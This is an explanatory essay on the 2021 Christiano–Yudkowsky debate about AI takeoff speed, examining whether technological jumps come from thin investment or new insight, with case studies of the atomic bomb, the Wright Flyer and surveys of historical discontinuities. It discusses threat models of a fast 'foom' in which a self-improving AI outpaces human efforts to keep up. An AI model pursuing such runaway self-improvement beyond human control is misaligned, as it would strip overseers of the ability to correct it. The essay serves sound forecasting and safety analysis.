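# Christiano and Yudkowsky on why technologies jump: thin investment or new insight

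## What Christiano and Yudkowsky claimed about technological jumps

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for two decades that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. In September 2021 they argued in writing about how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Both appealed to the history of technology. Christiano thinks it shows that important technologies usually improve step by step, and Yudkowsky thinks it shows that they often arrive suddenly.

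The period in which AI makes that move is the *takeoff*. It starts roughly when developers have *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with the broad range of abilities that humans have. A fast takeoff would last hours to months, and a slow one would last years. The debaters also used the word *foom* for an AI that improves itself so quickly that human efforts can't keep up.

The speed of takeoff matters for safety because it determines how much warning people get. Scott Alexander explained the difference in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In a slow takeoff, people would see that something dangerous was under way. Researchers could test systems slightly below human level, and governments would have time to respond, but many companies and states would be competing and none would control the outcome. In a fast takeoff,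 researchers would need to have safety methods ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever built the first such system would control the process alone. Alexander concluded that people who expect a slow takeoff should put more effort into steering government and corporate policy, and less into getting every technical detail right in advance.

The debate continued one from 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano argued for the gradual side in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even this slow takeoff would include a period of far faster growth than today's. Alexander reports that Christiano gave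 a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in a chat channel, and that night he and Christiano began to argue directly. They resumed on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who pressed both men to say where they differed. From 23 September to 2 October the discussion continued in a larger group that included Christiano and Richard Ngo of OpenAI. MIRI (2021) published the first of these transcripts on 22 November in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series edited by Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

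A *discontinuity* is a jump in some measure of a technology to well above its past trend. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical cases, measures these jumps by how many years of progress they would have taken at the earlier rate. If a speed record has risen by 10 km/h a year, and a new machine sets a record 50 km/h above the trend, the discontinuity is five years.

### Christiano's argument from crowded fields

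On 23 September Christiano said that he had "2 beliefs that combine disjunctively", meaning that either one is enough to make a big surprise unlikely. He believes that "it takes a lot of work to do stuff", which he called a strong empirical fact about technology. He also believes that larger returns draw more workers, a slightly weaker fact about sociology. If a large gain takes a lot of work, no small team can get it with one clever idea. If it takes little work, the prize would have attracted many people, and somebody would probably have taken part of it already. A small group can therefore produce a sudden and important jump only where both beliefs fail.

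The next step in the argument is that once many people have searched an area, they have found its easy improvements, and each further gain takes more work. Christiano allowed that a single AI project can leap ahead when its engineers learn a new trick. But he did not expect this at the state of the art ("sota"), "because the projects at sota have picked the low hanging fruit", as he put it on the first night. A large field's yearly progress is also the sum of many small improvements, so it varies less than the individual contributions do.

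Christiano predicted that AI would become such a field before it transformed the world. In 2021 he put yearly research spending at around $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he expected trillions. Any newcomer would then face "an industry that has invested trillions in cumulative R&D". He concluded that progress would be smooth in the sense that matters for takeoff, meaning that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the first world-changing system. If an AI can foom in a day, then years earlier there was one that could foom in a month, and that slower system would have taken off first. He still forecast very rapid change. On a simple model in which AI replaces human researchers, he expected AI output to double every year until the handover, then in six months, then in three.

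On 21 September Yudkowsky asked whether AGI would be more like an *innovation* or like a performance measure for a whole *industry*, and Christiano agreed that this was a fair account of their difference. An innovation here is a first prototype made by a few people, and an industry is a large field in which many small improvements add up. Christiano thought innovations seldom have big effects at that stage, because they "start small and then become more industry-like as they scale up". He regarded deep learning, which trains the large neural networks behind current AI, as "an absolutely stereotypical industry" that was already becoming more predictable.

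Christiano's argument depends heavily on its forecast of spending. He acknowledged that his view would come closer to Yudkowsky's if cumulative research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Investors would then be putting large sums into a field before anyone had had time to make the easy gains. The argument also assumes that people can tell where the large returns are, and Yudkowsky directed much of his criticism at that assumption.

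### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds and secrets

Yudkowsky agreed that technology often takes a lot of work, but he answered on 23 September that Christiano's conclusion needs further premises. The decisive step would have to cost something like $100 billion, and several parties would have to invest $10 billion first. Returns would also have to rise smoothly, without large thresholds, so that the $10 billion already brought large benefits. He wrote that a project sometimes takes 20 or even 200 people, but that core research teams often do not scale well past 50.

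Yudkowsky had argued at length against the premise of smooth returns in his commentary on the 2018 essay. He wrote that a precursor may contain 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later AI without having 95 percent of its intelligence, or anything near that share of its effect on the world. One of his examples was Bitcoin, since nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier that used 95 percent of the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions. He later added that a car able to handle 99 percent of road situations is "economically almost worthless". In his view, regulation adds another threshold, because officials can keep a useful AI out of transport or construction but can't stop one powerful enough to get around them. Technical quality could therefore rise smoothly for years while profits, and the investment that follows them, stayed small.

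On 15 September Yudkowsky wrote that advances very often occur "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Overlap means that several teams are pursuing the same design, so if one misses an improvement, another soon finds it. Heavy spending on a broad category does not show that such overlap exists. He compared the Wright Flyer with all spending on traveling machines, and the first atomic bomb with all military research. By the same reasoning, a trillion dollars spent on AI would not show that anybody was funding the path that leads to AGI. One group might spend $1 billion on that path before any other had spent $100 million.

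Later that day Yudkowsky restated the point using the investor Peter Thiel's term *secret*, meaning an important truth that can be found out but that few people know or believe. He argued that Christiano's view needs a world without secrets about AGI, in which many powerful actors know the path to it and how profitable it would be, and have invested as early as they could. In a world that worked this way, he wrote, companies would have had mRNA vaccine factories waiting when Covid-19 appeared. Chipmaking comes close to these conditions, and he granted that the first path to AGI might run through the middle of a well-funded field. But he objected to treating as the default a condition that only some highly competitive industries have met.

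Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued on 2 October that many startup founders believe they have a secret that will remake their industry, and that their stories sound plausible from the inside. If a plausible story is enough to give AI more than a 5 percent chance of such a jump, he could not see how to avoid giving all of those startups the same odds. He added that Thiel had been a phenomenal investor, but that none of the startups Thiel had backed to build ambitious physical technology had come close to its founding vision. Such secrets could still exist, but anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason specific to AI.

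Yudkowsky argued from human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech", he wrote, but less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment, so a small change to a brain can add a very wide range of abilities. Christiano had already replied in the 2018 essay that evolution was not optimizing chimpanzees for usefulness. He said AI developers will optimize their systems for usefulness, and will adopt an easy change that greatly increases it as soon as they can. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that such changes exist. Alexander was persuaded that the comparison should not carry much weight.

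### Where they agree and where they part

Both men expect jumps where investment is thin. Christiano said on the first night that things are easier to improve when nobody has spent much on them, and a week later he wrote that "you see big jumps in areas where few people work". The sparsely funded places Yudkowsky described fit that pattern. They also agreed that an AI able to foom in two years will come before one able to foom in two hours, but only Christiano thought the gap between them would clearly be more than two years.

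Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the decisive step in AI will come from a thinly funded area. Yudkowsky asked whether the system that ends the world had to be a plain example of technology already earning trillions, or whether it could be on a "weird outskirt" of that technology, where one group could suddenly outspend everyone before it. Christiano accepted that his view predicts the plain example. He thought it unlikely that a component would help with general problem-solving but be useless for the many things people already do with machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff".

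Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, traced the disagreement to how much researchers already know about building AGI. He wrote on 2 October that, in Christiano's picture, researchers already have basically all the fundamental insights AGI needs, and painstaking scaling remains. In Yudkowsky's picture, large insights are still missing, and things will probably go quickly once somebody finds them. Soares added that on Christiano's view AI has already had its Wright Flyer in AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. This difference explains how the two could share a rule about thin investment and still make opposite forecasts. If researchers already have the insights, more money and staff will speed up work whose direction everyone knows, but if an insight is missing, spending on present methods may not produce it.

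They named levels of spending that would count as evidence. Yudkowsky said that an outside observer should start to lean weakly toward Christiano once particular AGI projects cost more than $50 billion each, and that spending of $10 trillion would favor Christiano by a factor of perhaps 20. Christiano estimated that the whole effort, including chips and data centers, would cost about $10 trillion, and said that low overall growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky. Such figures can settle whether AI is a well-funded field but not whether the decisive step lies near its center, which was Yudkowsky's main point.

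Bensinger and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, disagreed about whether past technologies bear on the question. Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 who learns that a bomb based on new physics will one day destroy cities. That person could estimate the bomb's power only from the physics, and would learn almost nothing from the modest beginnings of the steam engine and the telescope. Shah answered that the rarity of jumps in other technologies gives a sensible starting estimate of the chance of a jump, 5 percent in his example, which people should revise when details of the technology justify it. Entirely new physics would justify a revision, he said, but he saw nothing comparable in AI.

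Christiano also looked to physics when he discussed nuclear weapons. In a separate post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he called the arguments for a nuclear discontinuity much stronger than those for any other technology, because nuclear reactions store energy at a vastly higher density than chemical ones and no other kind of energy lies in between. He explained other jumps by pointing to small, underfunded fields. Alexander paraphrased his answer about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as "there wasn't enough interest in AI to fill in the gaps". But Christiano said it was no coincidence that the atomic bomb came from a country spending so heavily on weapons.

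## The atomic bomb and the Wright Flyer

The atomic bomb is the hardest case for anyone who thinks important technologies improve step by step, and Christiano has treated it as the great exception since 2018. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave the basic figures in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. The best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times by 1960.

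### The size of the jump

Those figures compare explosives by weight. In a second post, Grace (2015) converted the jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. Over the 1,100 years up to the 1930s, the explosive power of a given weight doubled fewer than two times. The first nuclear weapons doubled it more than eleven times at once. At two doublings per 1,100 years, eleven would have taken 6,050 years, which Grace rounded to 6,000.

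AI Impacts' later case study, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Rounding probably accounts for the difference from Grace's figure. She used limits (fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years, and a jump of more than eleven doublings), so her result is a minimum. If power had doubled 1.7 times in those 1,100 years instead of twice, each doubling would have taken about 650 years and eleven would have taken about 7,100. AI Impacts assumed an exponential trend from early gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the bomb, and measured how far the Nagasaki bomb was above it. With a straight-line trend, or without the early gunpowder, the jump was still more than 3,000 years. The method understates the jump a little, because AI Impacts counted the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the weight of the explosive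 material in conventional ones.

The results for power per dollar are very different. AI Impacts looked at cost because some theories of continuous progress predict smooth improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in power per kilogram. The figures are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
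| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Nine atomic bombs built by 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| US plan of 2013 for 3,000 nuclear weapons | $400 |

Building one more early atomic bomb cost somewhat more than buying enough TNT for the same explosion. With development included, the bomb cost about ten times as much. The evidence is thin because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, and AI Impacts had no long price series to measure a trend. It concluded only that the first bombs were probably not surprisingly cheap.

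In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a short 2018 post, Christiano drew on a cost estimate from AI Impacts and asked readers to correct his numbers. He added a measure closer to what the bombing was for, the cost per person killed. He took a figure of roughly $10,000 per death for conventional firebombing from a thesis and assumed about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. On those figures, the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, even with the whole development cost included. He estimated that atomic bombs were ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 of them.

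Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of accounting. When Christiano and colleagues discussed the bomb on 21 September 2021, he asked whether Christiano would dismiss it too. He said the bomb arguably didn't change the outcome of the war, and "there is surely some graph you can draw" that makes nuclear weapons look like business as usual. He suggested plotting destruction per unit of the whole industry's spending instead of destruction per bomb. The table above is close to that graph, but nuclear weapons look ordinary on it only for the first few years, and Christiano's own estimate has them far ahead by 1950. Measuring by cost delays the jump by about five years without removing it. A commenter on the 2018 post proposed measuring the time needed per target instead. The jump then appears immediately, because one bomber could now do as much damage to a city as a whole campaign had done before.

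Christiano said that nuclear weapons took about four years to make and another four to become much more powerful than conventional explosives, at a time when the economy doubled roughly every 20 years. He guessed that a four-year lead would have let one country dominate all the others, and that in any other technology the lead would have to be much longer. Several commenters disagreed. The United States had a four-year monopoly, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet one in August 1949. One commenter pointed out that the country had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and that slow bombers would have had to carry them past the new jet fighters. If that is right, even nuclear weapons needed years of manufacturing before their military effect matched their explosive power.

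### Money and the bomb

Christiano generally explains jumps by saying that few people were working in the area. Whether this explains the atomic bomb depends on the date. Scientists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in 1938, and Grace (2015) writes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that physicists mostly came to believe nuclear weapons were plausible from about 1939. Before then, the problem was that nobody knew the opportunity existed, not that people were neglecting it.

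Once physicists did know, the money came quickly. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb, cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, according to estimates AI Impacts collected. Grace put it at roughly 1 percent of American GDP in 1943, spread over a few years. About 90 percent of the money went to building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. The project ran several methods of enriching uranium in parallel, which took around half the budget. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* attributes the expense mainly to haste. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the project tested a bomb less than three years later. After the war, other countries could start programs for much less.

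Christiano said on 21 September that the bomb was the "outer limit of what looks plausible" to him as a model for AI, a case in which somebody can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. He first said that the United States was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons, and that the bomb had taken a large fraction of its resources. Almost at once, he corrected himself, saying that the country accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending and that the Manhattan Project was only a couple of percent of total munitions spending.

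The corrected numbers partly support each side. The richest military power built the bomb, as Christiano would expect, and no small team could have done so. But Yudkowsky's complaint about broad categories applies too, since 98 percent of munitions spending went to other weapons. Someone who knew only that the world was spending enormous sums on explosives, and so expected them to improve smoothly, would have been wrong by thousands of years of progress.

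Grace argued that investing more, and earlier, would not have smoothed the curve. Even if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and had put a tiny effort into weapons every year, she thought, they would have gone from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones, without ever seeing a feeble one. She called her guesses speculative, but if she is right, spending affected when the bomb arrived and had little to do with the size of the jump. Thin investment would then be the wrong explanation for the largest jump in the debate. Christiano didn't use that explanation in his 2018 post either; he relied on the physics.

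### Why there were no weak atomic bombs

Grace's explanation has two parts. The first, which Christiano later cited too, is the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. In her list of energy densities, TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the densest chemical store listed, holds 142. The decay of tritium, the weakest nuclear source listed, releases about 584,000, and uranium in a breeder reactor releases about 81 million.

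But a better source of energy doesn't guarantee a jump. Grace compared the bomb with cars driven by turbojets, which can in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines. The first jet cars to beat piston cars were only slightly faster, and later jet cars improved on them. Early nuclear weapons could similarly have used so little of the available energy that they exploded like weak chemical bombs.

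The second part of her explanation is *critical mass*. A nuclear explosion needs enough material, packed closely enough, for each splitting nucleus to set off others. Below that point there is no explosion, so a builder can't start with a very weak bomb and improve it. Christiano similarly wrote in 2018 that builders can't really save money by making a weaker or less reliable nuclear weapon. He inferred that his continuous view makes no strong prediction about this case.

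A commenter on Grace's post objected that small nuclear weapons do exist. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium would blow itself apart before releasing most of its energy. Another reader answered that Grace meant power per unit of weight, and by that measure the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. He added that the important question is whether a weak device would have been much easier to build in 1945, which neither of them knew.

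A second nuclear comparison, easily confused with the first, also involves critical mass. As you add uranium to a pile, almost nothing happens until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction runs away. Yudkowsky has long suggested that an AI able to improve itself might behave like this. He returned to the idea when he and Christiano first argued, on 14 September 2021. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI great at it. Yudkowsky replied that there is a huge gap in behavior between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 rounds, a reaction at 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while one at 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky said that an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one in Chicago,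 but only an hour earlier.

Grace had warned in 2015 against confusing the runaway reaction inside one pile with the jump in explosives, because the reaction explains very little of the 6,000 years of progress. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first detonation, so even if physicists had built steadily stronger weapons in that time, explosives would have advanced by about 1,000 years of earlier progress each year. The rest of the jump comes from the move from chemical to nuclear energy, and Grace saw no obvious counterpart to that in AI. The history of explosives therefore gives little support to the idea of a runaway self-improving AI, which needs evidence about how AI systems improve.

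Yudkowsky would partly agree. He told Christiano on 21 September that he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", and that if it were just like nuclear weapons, he would not be so much more worried about it. He takes the bomb to show that such jumps can happen, but he expects one in AI for other reasons, mainly drawn from human evolution.

### The Wright Flyer

On the same day, Yudkowsky told Christiano that he could "as easily point to the Wright Flyer as an atomic bomb". The Wright Flyer is the better example for his argument about small teams, because Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flight in 1903 without backing on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had offered "the Wright Brothers focusing on stability and building a wind tunnel" in response to the request in Christiano's essay for cases where one key insight had made the difference.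 He added that they did build prototypes first, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower", so the change from not flying to flying was abrupt.

Yudkowsky thinks the Wrights found a secret outside the areas where the world was spending its transport money. Opinion at the time gives his view some support. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the debate written for a competition at UC Berkeley, opens with the astronomer Simon Newcomb's verdict that heavier-than-air flight was "impractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". If experts believed that, investors had little reason to search for the Wrights' answer, however much it might eventually be worth.

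Christiano replied that "you have to make the wright flyer much better before it's important". Improving it took an industry, and he thought this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight. The first aircraft would not compete with railways and ships for passengers or freight, so the inventor's immediate reward was small and few people tried. Newcomb's word "insignificant" fits this reading as well as his word "impossible" fits Yudkowsky's. The Berkeley summary mostly supports Christiano's view. Its author allows that the Wrights may have found a secret, but says they could do so largely because few others were looking, whereas everyone is competing to find the secrets of AI.

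Christiano's answer works for aircraft because an airplane can't improve itself. The Wright Flyer stayed a curiosity until many engineers had worked on its successors, and during those years everybody could see what was coming. Yudkowsky pointed out that he was thinking of "a thing that goes foom", a prototype that would bypass the economy without waiting for an industry to develop it. The Flyer is good evidence both that a small team can suddenly produce a new ability and that the world may take years to feel the effects, but we can't infer from it whether an AI prototype would need those years.

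### Where a field begins and ends

Both cases raise a problem with Christiano's rule. A commenter on LessWrong, one of the sites that published the debate, objected that the rule's predictions depend on how you draw the boundary around a field. When the Wrights began, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded, and it is unclear why the narrower field should be the relevant one. If a small group built a world-changing AI next year using some unknown "Technology X", a defender of the rule could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, and count the event as a success for the rule. No jump can count against the rule if its defenders can always attribute the jump afterwards to a narrow, empty field.

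The commenter also questioned the direction of cause and effect. Christiano thinks crowds make progress smooth, but a field will attract a crowd if it offers many small, profitable improvements rather than a few large, difficult ones. In that case, a crowd in AI is evidence about the kind of progress happening today, but only weak evidence that no large step lies ahead.

Christiano answered by drawing the boundary around a goal. If something is obviously very valuable, he argued, many people will try to achieve it in many different ways. He would be surprised if a technology that few people were working on rapidly overtook the best existing methods at a task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. Usually, a new approach starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In an important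 area, people notice it and invest heavily well before it takes the lead, so an observer can follow two smooth curves and see roughly when they will cross. He cited solar power, digital computers and early automobiles as examples.

This makes the rule testable if people name the goal and the measure beforehand. If the goal is moving people and goods, the Wright Flyer is no exception, because in 1903 it did not outperform any existing form of transport. The "Technology X" story would clearly break the rule if the new system did work that companies already pay for better than anything else could, and nobody had seen it gaining on its rivals. Another commenter, who shares Christiano's general view, expects that at least about three years before AI transforms the world, trends will show which technology will do it.

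The atomic bomb fails the same test. Governments were spending as much as they could on ways to destroy cities, and a method nobody knew about in 1937 had overtaken all the others by 1950 at the latest. The investment did come before the crossover, as Christiano says it usually does. But nobody outside the project could have watched nuclear weapons gain on conventional ones, because there was no weak nuclear weapon to measure before July 1945. His rule was wrong in this case, so the charge that it is unfalsifiable is mistaken. His remaining claim is that such cases are a small minority where the stakes and the spending are high. Two examples can't settle that, particularly when the debaters picked them because they were famous.

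## Surveys of past technologies: how common jumps are

Researchers have twice tried to count jumps across many technologies instead of arguing from famous examples. AI Impacts did the larger study, measuring past trends from historical data. The forecaster Nuño Sempere did a quicker one, judging 50 technologies after brief reading. Both collected cases that bear on whether thin investment causes jumps, though neither set out to test this.

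### How AI Impacts measured jumps

In 2015 AI Impacts had two good examples of abrupt progress, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and offered $50 to $500 for each additional good example. It expected to pay about $500 for another as good as nuclear weapons, and preferred jumps that were large, took less than a year and affected a broad category of technology (AI Impacts, 2015). It also asked on Facebook and Quora and searched for images of graphs showing abrupt changes. It collected about 90 suggestions, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

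For each case, they looked for a measure with usable data. For cotton gins, this could be the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day or the cost of cleaning it. At each data point, they decided what the trend had been until then. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly had another shape, and took the average rate between two chosen points. If progress sped up, they started a new trend only at the third fast point, so one surprising record did not raise their expectations.

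The calculation is easiest to follow for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* begins with their discovery in 1911, at about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, an average rise of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. The researchers subtract the one year that had passed, which leaves a jump of 140 years. Because they subtract elapsed time, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once does not count as a jump.

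AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It also calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged it a clear break from a well-established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new record can be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress. There were 88 such jumps, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

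| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
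| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1987 superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |

The superconductors are a good case for Yudkowsky. The leading theory, from 1957, appeared to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and the much warmer one followed a year later. The first discovery was a jump of only 26 years, but it showed that the supposed limit was wrong. This is close to a secret in Thiel's sense, since the experts had believed something false and a discovery in an unexpected material led to further advances. Other researchers passed 130 kelvin within seven years, but the next record at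 ordinary pressure came more than 30 years later, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

The transatlantic telegraph is harder to assign to one explanation. Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours and worked for about a month. A ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The second cable came eight years later, mostly for lack of backers. Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts and kept raising money for them. Grace thought he might have brought fast communication forward by years without much changing the size of the jump. Thin investment may explain why one person mattered so much, but the difference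 in speed between a ship and an electric signal explains most of the 2,085-year jump.

The 1919 transatlantic flight shows how smooth progress can produce an abrupt record. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, roughly four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count toward the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the 1,600 or so miles nonstop. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 mph, which liners matched in 1909. Grace noted that if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. So Yudkowsky is right that thresholds matter, but an observer who followed the range of aircraft could have predicted this one. Grace made the same point about the intercontinental missile.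 Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and a ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so a large jump was predictable once rockets approached that speed.

### Circumstances, effort and funding

The clearest pattern is that jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures close to the product's purpose. The 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as product features had 73 of the 88 jumps, including 32 of the 39 large ones. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its job had two jumps, neither of them large.

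This favors Christiano, who expects smooth progress on things many people are trying hard to improve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and its accuracy was poor. In both cases, somebody paid for a size or range that others had little reason to want. Still, six trends is a small sample, and the count includes jumps that were not robust.

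*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) offers some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Korzekwa found that the first version of a technology is almost always of little practical use, as Christiano expects. The first flight across the Atlantic, for example, ended in a crash landing. The atomic bomb was the clearest exception he knew. He also found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until one did. Few researchers in the race to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and doubts about penicillin did much to delay its development by ten years. If specialists are often this uncertain, investors cannot reliably fund the right path early, as Yudkowsky argues. Korzekwa had not checked these patterns rigorously, and he thought it about 50 percent likely that at least one was mostly wrong.

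Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards, whatever caused the jump.

AI Impacts never established how effort or funding affects jumps. In January 2015 Grace asked whether jumps come from a great insight, a new natural phenomenon or a large upfront investment. The project's working data later had a column for a rough guess, from 1 to 5, at the effort directed at each measure. But in 2020 Grace still listed as open whether more effort makes jumps rarer, and whether jumps come from insights more than from "turning known cranks of progress". Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree on these questions, so their dispute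 cannot be settled from the 38 trends without further work.

### How far to trust the counts

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large and robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that people had suggested as abrupt, so this share is a poor guide to technology in general, and the group calls its results a loose upper bound. The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, which may be a more useful figure for a forecaster. Such jumps still accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in an average trend.

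The results also depend on which curve is fitted to the data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of trend only if ship size was growing linearly or exponentially. The Royal Navy's largest ships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and against that curve the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. Land speed records show no jump when AI Impacts fits one straight line to all of them, and four moderate jumps when it splits them into several periods.

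Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the measure. Penicillin transformed medicine, and treating syphilis was one of its main uses, but the researchers found no jump in progress at reducing American syphilis deaths because treatment was already improving quickly. Grace expected errors in the details but said she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

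### The survey of 50 technologies

Sempere wanted to estimate how common jumps are without relying on cases chosen for their abruptness. In *a prior for technological discontinuities* he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, because he reasoned that its editors had not been thinking about jumps. He usually read the Wikipedia article on each and used his judgment. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies, although he marked one of the 12, the transistor, only as a "maybe".

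Sempere guessed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, or 4 of the 50 technologies on his list. A commenter who knew AI Impacts' work partly checked this guess. AI Impacts had studied eight of the technologies, seven of which Sempere had rated as big jumps, and had found large and robust jumps in three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would be confirmed, or 10 percent of the whole list. Sempere raised his own estimate for AI to 30 percent but said he had no principled method for doing so.

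Sempere posted his table in late 2021 under the discussion in which Christiano and colleagues had used 5 percent as a starting estimate, and said that his own rate was much higher. Rohin Shah replied that 24 percent was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that the debate was about a far larger jump than most of Sempere's, at the particular point when AI reaches roughly human ability. Shah added that people had worked on AI for 60 years and were putting great effort into it, so they had probably found the easy gains. He also knew of nothing specific that should cause a jump in AI, whereas he thought people could have foreseen many of the past jumps. These reasons took his estimate well below 5 percent, before he allowed for the chance that his whole way of thinking was mistaken.

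Shah then went through the 12 cases, warning that he knew little about most of them. He set aside petroleum because nobody had been trying to maximize oil use, and cars because Sempere's jump was in the speed of production, which few had yet tried to improve. Radar advanced quickly in wartime because governments put more effort into it, as the gradual view predicts. That left nuclear weapons, printing, probably aluminium, rockets if the numbers were right, and perhaps spaceflight. This is four or five in 50, close to Sempere's reduced estimate.

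Printing shows both the appeal of the investment account and a weakness in it. Shah estimated that when the press appeared, Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year, using some 25,000 person-years of labor, and that far less work went into finding a better method. Because few people were looking for one, a single inventor could make a large gain. But the market was large, and another commenter pointed out that water-powered mills had already enlarged it before Johannes Gutenberg by making paper cheap. Society was spending heavily on books and very little on new ways to make them, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that money often misses the path that matters. AI Impacts did not count the press as a robust jump, because its figures for book production are 50 or 100 years apart, but it did find that the doubling time of production fell from 104 years to 43.

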